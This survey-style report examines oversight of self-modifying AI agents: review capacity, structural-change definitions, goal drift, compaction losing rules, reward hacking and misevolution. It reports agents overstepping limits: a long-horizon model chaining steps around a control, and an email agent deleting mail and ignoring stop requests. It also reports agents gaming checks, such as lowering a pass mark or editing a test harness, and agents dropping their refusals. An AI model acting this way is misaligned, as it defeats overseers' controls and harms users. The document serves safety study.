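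The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so pull requests per reviewer about doubled. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share checked by an automated reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout, but approved about twice as many changes without comment.

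The thinner review caused no obvious harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These coarse measures can miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The study also covered only one company with generous AI budgets, and He and colleagues see its productivity gain as an upper bound. The main finding for review capacity is that, even with automated checks, people did not look more closely at the changes they still reviewed.

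A wider survey of 224 organisations' repositories, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), suggests that reviewers aren't simply neglecting AI-written code. People reviewed AI pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. A few very prolific accounts may explain much of the gap.

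### Acceptable steps, unacceptable outcome

A reviewer who reads every approval prompt can still miss a violation that results from several actions combined. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a company database and then emails someone outside the company. Either action may be fine alone, but together they may leak confidential data. To judge the email request, the reviewer needs to know what the agent read earlier. The paper reports no experiments, but OpenAI described a real case a few months later.

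OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. During limited, monitored use by staff, it did things that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests hadn't caught. In one case, it was told to post results only on an internal channel, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them publicly instead.

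In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A control stopped its first attempt, but the model then got around the control through a series of steps. OpenAI argues that each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

The model had told the user in its comments that it was working around the control. Anthropic's classifier would not have received those comments. Removing the agent's text protects the classifier against persuasion but also discards evidence of intent. For this reason, Anthropic regards its classifier and monitoring a model's reasoning as complementary.

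OpenAI paused internal use of the model, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to retain its instructions better over long runs. It also built a trajectory monitor, which evaluates the whole sequence of actions instead of each action alone. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

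To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new system caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the misses low severity. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. One missed command would have ended every process the model had permission to end on its server, but it timed out before running, so the low severity rating may be partly due to luck.

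OpenAI then restored limited access. It reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks and said it was still tuning the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI is candid about the failures, but the replay is only a modest test of the remedy because it used situations OpenAI already knew about, and the original problem was behaviour that its tests had not anticipated.

### Fewer human decisions or more automatic ones?

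One response to this evidence is to save people's attention for fewer, larger decisions. The 39% rejection rate for plans supports this, as does *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which models a reviewer who tires with each request. In the model, sending every risky action to that reviewer can be less safe than sending fewer. But this result comes from a simulation, and in Yan's study, the group with standing rules saw fewer prompts and approved more overreach. None of these studies tested whether people would find a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

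The other response is to automate more of the review. The case for this is fairly strong for routine commands, since a classifier doesn't tire and Anthropic's caught far more than people did in the same test. But most of the evidence comes from the company that sells the classifier, and the classifier was weakest at judging what the user had authorised. Salerno and colleagues also want permission systems to distinguish what an agent may do from what its user intended.

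The two responses are compatible. Software can screen routine actions and people can decide the rest, but somebody has to choose which decisions reach a person. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review. Some developers already use AI for part of that choice. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% reported using it to prioritise their attention between changes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes that whoever oversees an agent should not benefit from approving its output.

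A decision's size alone is a poor guide to whether a person should review it. If the payments engineer had reviewed a plan that evening, it would have been to fix the open bugs and keep the tests passing, and the engineer would have had no reason to reject it. Nine rounds later, a small edit to a settings file lowered the pass mark. A rule would have to be based on what an edit changes to send that one to separate review.

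## Which changes count as structural?

There is no standard definition of a structural change to an agent. Some laws define a major change to an AI system, but regulators have barely begun to adapt such rules to agents. In the United States, the April 2026 interagency guidance on banks' models does not cover generative or agentic AI. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) concludes that US supervisors have no template for controlling changes to agentic systems.

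Researchers identify structural changes in three main ways. Some list parts of the agent and count any change to those parts as structural. Others judge a change by whether it widens the agent's authority, lasts longer, applies more broadly or is harder to undo. A third group measures what the agent can do before and after the change.

### By component

Component rules are the easiest to automate, because software can detect that a settings file or a tool has changed without interpreting the change. A full list of components would include the goal, permissions, tools, memory, evaluator, update procedure and weights, but published lists differ. Gong and colleagues name five domains: stored agent state such as memory and skills, the model, evaluation and feedback, the hardware and execution platform, and the update process. The five in *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) are pretraining, later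 alignment training, the agent's description of itself, memory, and weight changes after deployment. Tallam's list omits permissions and the evaluator, so lowering a pass mark would count as a change on Gong and colleagues' list but not on Tallam's.

The update procedure is a particularly strong candidate for the list because a weaker rule for admitting skills can let in many unsafe ones, whereas a single unsafe skill affects the tasks that use it. Gong and colleagues add that tests designed for the old procedure may not cover what the new one produces.

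A component rule can be too strict or too loose. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) compares two policies. One takes a digital fingerprint of the agent's whole state and cancels its authorisation if a single byte changes, which detects every change but rejects many harmless updates. The other cancels authorisation only when the agent's list of tools changes, so it misses new instructions, weaker approval rules, and changes to the remote service behind a tool that keeps its name.

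Risk can rise even when no component changes. An agent that moves from testing code to pushing it to a shared repository has the same model, harness and tools, but its next action can affect other people's work. Conversely, a new model can be a minor change. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) sorts changes to AI data analysts into six kinds by the evidence each requires. Swapping in a new model needs no further evidence if developers have already validated a rule that covers every analysis the system may run, and the new model can only choose among those analyses.

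### By effect

Zhang and Zhang separate an agent's competence (what it can work out) from what its tools let it attempt and from its authority, meaning the effects the surrounding system will permit. In their model, a user's grant sets a ceiling on those effects, $B$, that nothing the agent does can raise. The authority active at time $t$ is

$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B$$

where $P_t^{\text{prop}}$ is the authority proposed while the agent runs. The intersection keeps only the part that also lies within $B$. Good performance can justify using more of what the user already allowed, but it can't extend the limit.

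As well as a ceiling on what the agent can do, the grant lists the kinds of change that don't suspend it. Zhang and Zhang call this list the transition envelope, and it establishes whether the agent is still the one the user authorised. Any other change suspends the grant, even if it doesn't let the agent do anything new.

In the payments example, the ceiling might be the repository and the test environment. Production credentials are outside it, so the agent would need a new grant to use them, however many bugs it had fixed. Lowering the pass mark gives the agent no new access, but it weakens a check the engineer was relying on. Zhang and Zhang recommend blocking changes to enforcement mechanisms, such as verifiers and approval rules, until someone with higher authority outside the agent approves them.

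The paper proves that the agent's effects stay under the ceiling if a monitor outside the agent's control checks every protected action and correctly bounds what each action can do. The proof doesn't establish that the agent is doing what the user wanted. The paper also doesn't measure how often ordinary changes would suspend a grant. Frequent suspensions would bring back the approval fatigue seen with permission prompts.

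A change can also require review without altering what the agent may do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls a change "authorization-relevant" if it requires reevaluation, and "authority-material" if the reevaluation then alters the agent's effective authority. Revising an agent's memory, for example, might require a new check that leaves its permissions unchanged. Whether an edit matters could therefore depend on the agent's permissions.

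Reviewing changes one at a time can miss their combined effect. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two modified versions of itself. Each version passes review and inherits the full budget, so together they can spend 200. Reviewers would have to track the total across all active versions to notice the increase.

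### The transition test

In their October 2026 survey of self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues propose a test that follows one piece of information through an agent. Each time the agent stores, summarises, copies or uses the information, a reviewer asks what moved, which safety attributes changed, and what later action became authorised. These attributes include the information's source, authority, scope, privacy and expiry, and whether anyone can still correct it.

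Their example is the sentence "for this user, choose the fastest option even if it costs more", whose influence depends on the role the agent gives it. It is an untrusted claim when it appears on a web page and becomes a preference when the agent stores it in long-term memory. As a workflow rule, it can steer many later tasks, and in a template for tool calls, it can affect purchases.

The survey arranges these roles in five levels:

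- Observation: the agent may quote a web page or a tool's output as evidence, but nothing more.
- Evidence: the information may support reasoning if it keeps its source, scope and date.
- Task context: it may shape the current task, and should then expire.
- Procedure: it has become a skill or workflow rule, which needs explicit approval before use.
- Action: it can affect the outside world, so the system needs a record of the actor, target, permission and way to undo it.

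Information can rise through these levels even when nobody attacks the agent and every statement is true. For example, an agent might have three notes that a user wants short answers in one project. If its summary leaves out the project, it turns the notes into a general preference for short answers. Permission to store information is separate from permission to act on it, so Chen and colleagues want one check when the agent saves information and another when it uses it.

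They add stricter requirements for "promotion", which turns evidence from one episode into something more lasting, more general or able to trigger actions. Someone must have authorised the new role, the safety conditions must still hold in the new setting, contrary evidence must remain available, and reviewers must be able to trace the result back to its source. The skill saved in round 6 doesn't meet these requirements, because it turned one night's inconsistent test results into a standing rule that nobody approved. Later rounds that skip those tests also can't produce the evidence that would show the rule was wrong.

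The transition test works best when the agent keeps readable records. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that summaries and learned representations partly erase that record, so a reviewer can apply the test to a saved skill far more easily than to retrained weights. They also describe the five levels as a conceptual guide, so deciding which level a note has reached takes judgment.

### A score for how hard each layer is to govern

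Tallam combines a component list with a measure of effect. Each layer of the agent receives a "governance load":

$$g = \frac{\mu c(1-r)}{o+\varepsilon}$$

The terms are:

- $\mu$, the mutation rate: how often the layer changes, from 0 to 1.
- $c$, downstream coupling: how strongly the layer affects later behaviour, from 0 to 1.
- $r$, reversibility: how easily people can restore the layer, from 0 to 1. The formula uses $1-r$, so the score rises as restoring it gets harder.
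- $o$, observability: how easily people can inspect the layer, from just above 0 to 1.
- $\varepsilon$, a small constant, set at 0.05, that keeps the score from becoming extreme when $o$ is close to zero.

For memory, Tallam uses $\mu = 0.70$, $c = 0.80$, $r = 0.35$ and $o = 0.55$:

$$g = \frac{0.70 \times 0.80 \times 0.65}{0.55 + 0.05} = \frac{0.364}{0.60} \approx 0.61$$

For a self-description file, which tells the agent what kind of assistant it is, the values are $\mu = 1.00$, $c = 0.50$, $r = 0.95$ and $o = 1.00$:

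$$g = \frac{1.00 \times 0.50 \times 0.05}{1.00 + 0.05} = \frac{0.025}{1.05} \approx 0.02$$

The file changes more often than memory, but people can read it, compare versions and restore an old one. They can read stored memories too, but they can't easily tell how strongly those memories will shape later decisions. Weight changes score highest, at 0.90. They are less frequent than memory changes, but very hard to inspect or reverse.

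Tallam chose these values for illustration and did not measure them, so the ranking is not an empirical finding. The ranking is also sensitive to the inputs. A rollback experiment in the same paper suggests that restoring the file may not restore the agent's earlier behaviour, so $r$ for the file could be lower. If it were 0.50 instead of 0.95, the file's score would be 0.24, about ten times higher.

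The formula also gives little weight to rare events. If permissions were a layer, a grant of production credentials might score close to zero, because such grants are infrequent, easy to see and revocable. But an agent could misdirect real money before anyone revoked the credentials. The score is more useful for deciding how closely to monitor a layer than for deciding whether a change needs review.

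### By measured capability

A capability rule compares test results from before and after a change. *Silent Updates* (2026) proposes one for AI systems already in use. Developers would fully re-evaluate a system if an update moved benchmark scores past a set threshold, significantly changed what the system refuses to do, or introduced a dangerous capability. Smaller shifts in behaviour would require updated documentation. The proposal also relies on a list of components, such as system prompts and tool access, and developers would have to disclose changes to them.

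*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) measures whether an update stayed within its intended range. The developer declares which inputs should produce different behaviour, and an audit checks the rest of the model's traffic for changes. Even an improvement outside the declared range counts as "leakage", because the method is meant to locate changes, not evaluate them.

Tests can reveal a large change in ability that would not appear in a list of model versions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them.

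On ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction on long conversations. The two best scores came from different reasoning settings, but the gap remains when the setting is the same:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
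|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better on the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off than on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the Standard harness. Moving from Sol to Astra therefore added about 55 percentage points, and changing Astra's harness added another 37. The second gain couldn't have been much larger because it brought the score close to 100%. Sol had benefited from a similar change in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining reasoning and turning on compaction tripled Sol's results. In one game, no frontier model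 on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, but Sol solved all six with the new settings.

These results come from one benchmark of games with fixed rules, and the effect may be smaller on other tasks. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, so the higher score doesn't replace the lower one. But a developer who repeats capability tests only after changing the weights could miss a gain as large as one from a new model.

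### The payments library under each approach

The three approaches agree about the yen patch but disagree about the other changes.

| Change | By component | By effect | By measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: fixes yen refunds | Not structural, since only the product changes | Not structural, since the agent gains no lasting power | No change in the agent |
| Round 6: saves a skill that skips unreliable tests | Structural if the list includes skills | Structural, since one night's evidence becomes a lasting rule | Probably no change |
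| Round 9: lowers the pass mark from 98% to 95% | Structural if the list includes the evaluator | Disputed: no new access, but a weaker check on later fixes | No real change, though more fixes count as done |
| Round 12: requests production credentials | Structural if granted | Structural if granted, since the agent could reach live payments | Probably no change |

The yen patch still needs careful code review, but it doesn't change how the agent will work or who will check it.

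A capability rule alone would probably send none of these changes to separate review, because the agent is about as good at programming in round 12 as it was in round 1. Production credentials would give the agent access to real money, which a coding benchmark wouldn't measure.

People who judge changes by their effect disagree about whether lowering the pass mark is structural. If authority means only access to files and accounts, the edit is minor because the agent gains no new access. But the lower standard applies to every later fix until someone notices, and rechecking the fixes accepted in the meantime could take much longer than restoring the setting. That is a good reason to treat the edit as structural.

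A component rule with a full list would flag the skill, the pass mark and the credentials, but it would also flag a skill that only formats dates. The working definition avoids some of these false alarms because it classifies a change by what it alters (goals, permissions, capabilities, the evaluator or the way of updating) rather than where the agent stores it. For example, a memory entry about indentation is not structural, but one stating that the agent may skip approvals is, because it changes how the agent treats its permissions.

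### Why use a list if it will miss things?

Reviewers often can't know a change's effects until they test it, so requiring them to know the effects before deciding whether to test is circular. Classifying changes by the component they modify avoids this problem, but no fixed list will cover every structural change. For example, few people would have listed "keep reasoning between requests" as a major change before seeing the ARC-AGI-3 scores.

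Predefined tests can also miss problems. Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that learns to modify its own test harness instead of bypassing a permission check. Tests for permission bypass would miss this. Even if a new test later detects the behaviour, reviewers can't assume the latest update caused it, because earlier versions may have had the same fault.

Zhang and Zhang have a good answer to the circularity. They offer six classes of change as a "sensitivity checklist", which tells reviewers what to re-evaluate without deciding the outcome:

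- the agent's control state, including its model, instructions and memory
- its tools and access
- delegation to other agents
- the phase of the task
- the trust placed in outside content that becomes lasting input
- the mechanisms that enforce its limits

The classes overlap. A change that matches any of them prompts a check, after which the user or system may continue the grant, narrow it, suspend it or ask for a new one. Because the list only prompts a check, it doesn't have to predict a change's effects, and including a harmless change leads only to an unnecessary check.

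This answer doesn't help with a change that nobody listed, because nothing would prompt the check. Developers could run periodic tests on the whole agent, whether or not the log contains a listed change. They could also treat any unlisted change as reviewable by default, though that moves back towards the policy of cancelling authorisation whenever a single byte changes. Zhang and Zhang propose measuring how many harmless changes would suspend a grant, but they have not yet run that study.

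## Can an agent's goal shift during ordinary iteration?

An agent can depart from its goal partway through a task even when nobody has edited its weights, memory, tools or settings. Researchers call this goal drift. Unlike a new skill or a lower pass mark, it leaves no edit for a reviewer to find.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta AI, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to. Simon Willison's weblog reproduces her account, and the AI Incident Database records it as *Incident 1542*. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the resulting summary left the instruction out. The agent started clearing old mail and kept going after she told it to stop. The lost instruction would explain why the agent started,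 but not why it ignored her later messages.

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for drift:

- A summary drops a constraint, as in Yue's account.
- The agent imitates its own earlier actions, which fill more and more of its context.
- A subgoal displaces the goal it was supposed to serve.
- Something the agent reads while working, such as an email or a code comment, pushes it towards a competing objective.

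### The first measurements

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, AIES 2025) reports the founding experiment on this question. The models it tested are now old, but later researchers have reused the experiment's design.

The agent manages a portfolio for a fictional firm in a simulated stock market. Its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of its context) gives it one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each round is one trading quarter, in which the agent reads an update and buys or sells. Every stock helps one goal and harms the other, so the agent's trades show which goal it is following.

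Arike and colleagues introduced the competing goal in two ways. In the pressure setting, the agent received 30 quarters of news articles and emails that favoured the competing goal, such as pleas from a pension fund for higher returns. None directly told the agent to change its goal. In the goal-switching setting, the system prompt instructed the agent to pursue the competing goal first, as a step towards the real one, and to switch back once it reached a target. This phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, and the researchers scored the ten quarters that followed. They also combined the two settings.

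They measured drift through action and drift through inaction, comparing each run with a baseline run that had no competing goal:

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

$$GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b)$$

Here $\phi$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in stocks that suit its real goal, and $\psi$ is the share of its final portfolio still in stocks that suit the temporary goal. The subscripts $b$ and $e$ mark the baseline and the run under evaluation. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks in the baseline and 60% in the test, its action score is 0.2. The inaction score applies only to goal switching, where the agent should sell what it bought in the first phase. Both scores range from 0 (no drift) to 1 and are averaged over 20 random seeds.

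The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt simply stated the goal, action scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, had the worst scores on the profit goal. A more forceful prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only" and told it to ignore the other goal, greatly reduced drift in every model.

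Goal switching was harder, even with the forceful prompt. Without outside pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a 16-quarter first phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's action score never rose above zero in 240 runs, but its inaction score reached 0.72 with pressure and a 64-quarter first phase. It stopped buying the wrong stocks but didn't sell the ones it held, which a monitor that checked only new purchases would have missed.

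The researchers asked each agent at the end to state its goal, and the answers roughly matched the scores. Drifting agents often described a mixture of the two goals, and some that had also been under pressure named the competing goal as their own. This suggests that they were not just trading badly, although an agent could also have inferred its answer from the trades in its context.

#### Does a longer context cause drift?

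Drift grew with the length of the first phase, which took up about 91,000 tokens at 64 quarters. To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced that phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift fell sharply in almost every case, so distance from the original instruction explains little of the drift.

They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. The more of these replies the context contained, the worse the agents did afterwards, which suggests the agents were copying the pattern. But most of the correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

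Stronger support comes from a third test, in which the researchers emptied the context but left the portfolio as it was. Drift then no longer rose with the length of the first phase. A long context therefore seems to do harm mainly because it holds many examples of the agent pursuing something else. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports a compatible result from a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs that collapsed, but the collapses were not clearly linked to the context window filling up.

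### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading task with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under the original kind of pressure, GPT-4o mini still drifted, but the newer models showed at most minor fluctuations.

Each model then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. The new model saw 30 quarters of GPT-4o mini's trading and traded for ten more. The system prompt still contained the original goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the drifted direction. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

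Recovery was harder still when a model inherited a long subgoal. After GPT-4o mini had spent 32 quarters on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters of taking over. The other models generally put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones, much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in the earlier study.

An agent's own history can have a similar effect. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the system prompt to set the emissions goal without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched. A developer who edits an agent's instructions during a run shouldn't assume the agent will follow the new ones.

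Inherited drift was much weaker in a second environment, where the agent set the order of patients in an emergency-room queue and had to put insured patients first. Most models there recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. In the trading task, the takeover test under pressure also used a single drifted run, so it shows that models can inherit drift but not how often they would.

This matters for any loop where one agent continues another's work or the user switches to a stronger model halfway through. A stronger model that receives the full transcript won't necessarily return to the original goal. Giving it only the original goal and the current files may be safer, since emptying the context removed the trend in the earlier study.

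### Summaries that lose the limits

Compaction also removes old examples, but it can remove the user's rules with them. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild an existing program. The opening message sets three rules: the agent must not copy the original, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. On average, 0.9 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction and 1.9 after the tenth, even though the summarising prompt included an instruction to preserve constraints.

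Each summary builds on the previous one, so a rule dropped from one summary doesn't come back in later ones. Part of the rise may also be due to which models are in the average, because models compact at different rates and only some reached a tenth compaction.

Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them. It dropped only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. According to the researchers, this is because an agent can recover the purpose of its work from the files it has written, while a rule such as "don't touch this folder" may exist only in the conversation.

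An agent that loses a rule won't necessarily break it. On ProgramBench, cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain how it started. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides more direct evidence on whether losing a rule leads to violations. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by routine work and then a request that would break it. No model broke the rule with the full history in view, but after one compaction, models broke it in 30% of runs. In a sample of 81 compacted runs that Chen rescored, models broke the rule in none of the 18 runs where compaction preserved it, compared with 40% of the 63 where it was lost.

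After compaction, violations of organisation-specific rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms such as protecting private keys, which models often respect without being told. The summaries had a tight word limit, and violations became rarer as Chen relaxed it. Compaction had no effect when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved, so a developer can avoid much of this problem with little effort.

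In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction does harm by itself. Their simulated agents did ordinary work, such as preparing to roll back a faulty software release while waiting for its owner to approve the rollback. None of 100 runs crossed the limits on what the agent could do when the compaction summary kept those limits, but 87% did when the summary omitted them. In a larger experiment, an urgent deadline raised violations by only about 3 percentage points.

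Ying and colleagues deliberately removed the limits and used four kinds of task that had already produced many violations, so the 87% figure is not an estimate of how often agents go wrong. In the larger experiment, agents still crossed visible limits in 9% of the runs where a forbidden action was available.

In these examples, the agent keeps its task but loses a limit on how to do it. That counts as goal drift only if the limit was part of the goal. For Yue it clearly was, since she had asked for suggestions, not an empty inbox.

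### Pressure from a competing value

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested goal drift in a code repository. The agent had a file of standing instructions to favour one value over another, for example by writing passwords directly into test code for convenience. It then handled 12 requests in files whose comments argued for the opposite. Three models did ten runs of each version.

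GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were much more likely to abandon an instruction that conflicted with security or privacy than one that supported them. One test instructed GPT-5 mini to skip a repeated security check for speed. It complied at first, but by the ninth request it broke the instruction in every run. In one test, Grok Code Fast 1 instead shifted away from protecting privacy and exposed private data after comments argued that the data was useful.

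Violations tended to rise as the agent worked through more requests, so a check on the first few would have missed many of them. The repositories were small, and the researchers designed the instructions to force a choice between two values. The results also suggest that an agent can drift towards behaviour many users would prefer. An agent that refuses to put passwords in code may be behaving sensibly, but it still isn't following its operator's instructions, and someone could exploit that tendency by planting false security warnings.

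### Rising scores and falling quality

A related problem, in-context reward hacking, can occur when a model repeatedly refines its output. Reward hacking means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure, and here it happens without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a model rewrite college application essays over five rounds. The same model, with a different prompt, scored each version and suggested improvements. Human annotators graded the essays separately using the same rubric.

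With GPT-3.5, the model's scores rose well above the human ones, and the human scores fell in the last round. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap. The gap between model and human scores was clear when the writer and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. A GPT-3.5 judge that saw each essay without history gave scores close to the human ones, which supports the advice to use a reviewer with fresh context.

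Pan and colleagues also describe a concurrent study led by Alexander Pan, in which a model revised tweets to increase engagement and the tweets became more toxic. The objective didn't change, but it left out something people cared about, and this omission mattered more as optimisation continued.

In both studies, each round of refinement changed only the model's output, an essay or a tweet. An agent can also refine its policy, the way it chooses actions. Suppose an agent in the payments example tries a test refund and gets an error because the amount is over a limit. Correcting a mistake in the amount would refine its output, but starting to split large refunds into several small ones would refine its policy. The policy could change while the agent's weights stay the same, because the error message remains in its context and influences what it does next.

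A reviewer can find a toxic tweet by reading it, but would notice the split refunds only by looking at the whole sequence.

### A changed goal, a vague goal or a changed plan?

An agent may act unexpectedly even though its goal hasn't changed, because the goal was vague from the start or the agent found a better way to reach it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that testers have no agreed criterion for telling drift from acceptable adaptation. It counts changing priorities after new intelligence as adaptation and optimising for a wrong interpretation of intent as drift. But if an agent misread its orders at the outset and has pursued the same goal since, it hasn't drifted.

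The experiments above suggest some practical tests:

| Evidence | Changed goal | Vague goal | Changed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early rounds | Actions fit the goal, then depart from it | Some actions already miss what the user meant | Actions fit the goal before and after the change |
| What came before the change | A lost instruction, many contrary examples, or pressure | Nothing in particular | A new fact that bears on the goal |
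| A fresh agent with the same instructions and files | Usually follows the goal | Often makes the same mistake | Chooses a similar plan once it has the new fact |
| Clearer instructions | May help | Usually fix the problem | Make little difference |

Menon and colleagues ran a version of the last test. Some agents said they were following the right goal but kept part of their money in the wrong stocks. The prompt hadn't made clear that they should use the whole budget, including the stocks they already held. When the researchers spelled this out, GPT-5 mini followed the goal consistently, while most other models improved slightly or not at all. The vague instruction therefore probably caused much of GPT-5 mini's apparent drift.

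That test isn't enough by itself, because forceful wording also protected agents against pressure in the original experiment. Restarting with a fresh agent gives better evidence if the developer does it several times, since runs may differ by chance. An agent's own explanation is also useful, but it is weaker evidence than its actions.

Pressure can also look like new information. Saebo and colleagues planted comments, some of which imitated urgent notices from a legal department. Obeying such a notice may be a legitimate change of plan if it is real and comes from someone with authority over the agent, but if anyone could have written it, the agent should ask before abandoning its instructions. Obeying looks the same in both cases, so a reviewer has to check who issued the notice.

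The agent in the payments example may have lowered the pass mark because its instructions were vague, not because its goal had drifted. The engineer told it to keep the tests passing but never said that the pass mark had to stay at 98%. If fresh agents with the same instructions also lowered it, the instructions would be the likelier cause. If only agents with a long night's work in their context did so, drift would be more plausible. The edit needs review in either case, but a vague goal calls for a clearer instruction, while drift calls for a fresh start or a preserved rule.

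### Is drift shrinking as models improve?

There is good evidence that the original form of drift has shrunk. All four models in the first study drifted under pressure, but almost none of the newer models in the replication did. GPT-4 also showed less in-context reward hacking than GPT-3.5. Newer models may write better summaries too. On ProgramBench, GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.7 of the three rules per compaction, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 comes from a different developer and ran at a higher reasoning setting, so its lower number isn't clear evidence of progress over time.

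These results don't show that drift is disappearing from real work. The replication used a more explicit prompt than the original and tested no models released in 2026, and many of the models it did test still inherited drift. Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare future frontier models because it is too simple. Agents also run much longer in practice than in these experiments, and OpenAI had to train its long-running model to retain instructions better. If an agent drifts half as often per round but its tasks take twice as many rounds, it will drift just as often per task.

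A fair test would give successive generations of models the same long, realistic tasks, with the same harness and wording, and record how many rounds each model completes before it first departs from its goal. The optimistic view would be wrong if that number didn't rise, or if it rose more slowly than the length of the tasks people assign. It would also be less convincing if the newest models kept inheriting drift from weaker ones, because better models would then do little to prevent drift in loops that pass work from one agent to another.

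## Can self-improvement weaken safeguards or add capabilities unnoticed?

Goal drift within one task usually ends with the task. But an agent that saves what it learns carries the effects into later work, and these can extend well beyond the skill it was practising. For example, a coding agent that learns only from ordinary bug fixes may become more willing to write harmful code. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) named this problem misevolution in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, meaning unintended harmful change in an agent that updates itself from experience.

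### Four routes to misevolution

Shao and colleagues tested four ways an agent can change itself: retraining its model, accumulating memories, adding tools and optimising its workflow. The table gives one result for each and the effect of the remedy they tried. Higher percentages mean safer behaviour.

| Route | Measure | Before | After | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
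| Memory | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools | Refusals of outside code with hidden malware | No comparison | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

#### Retraining the model

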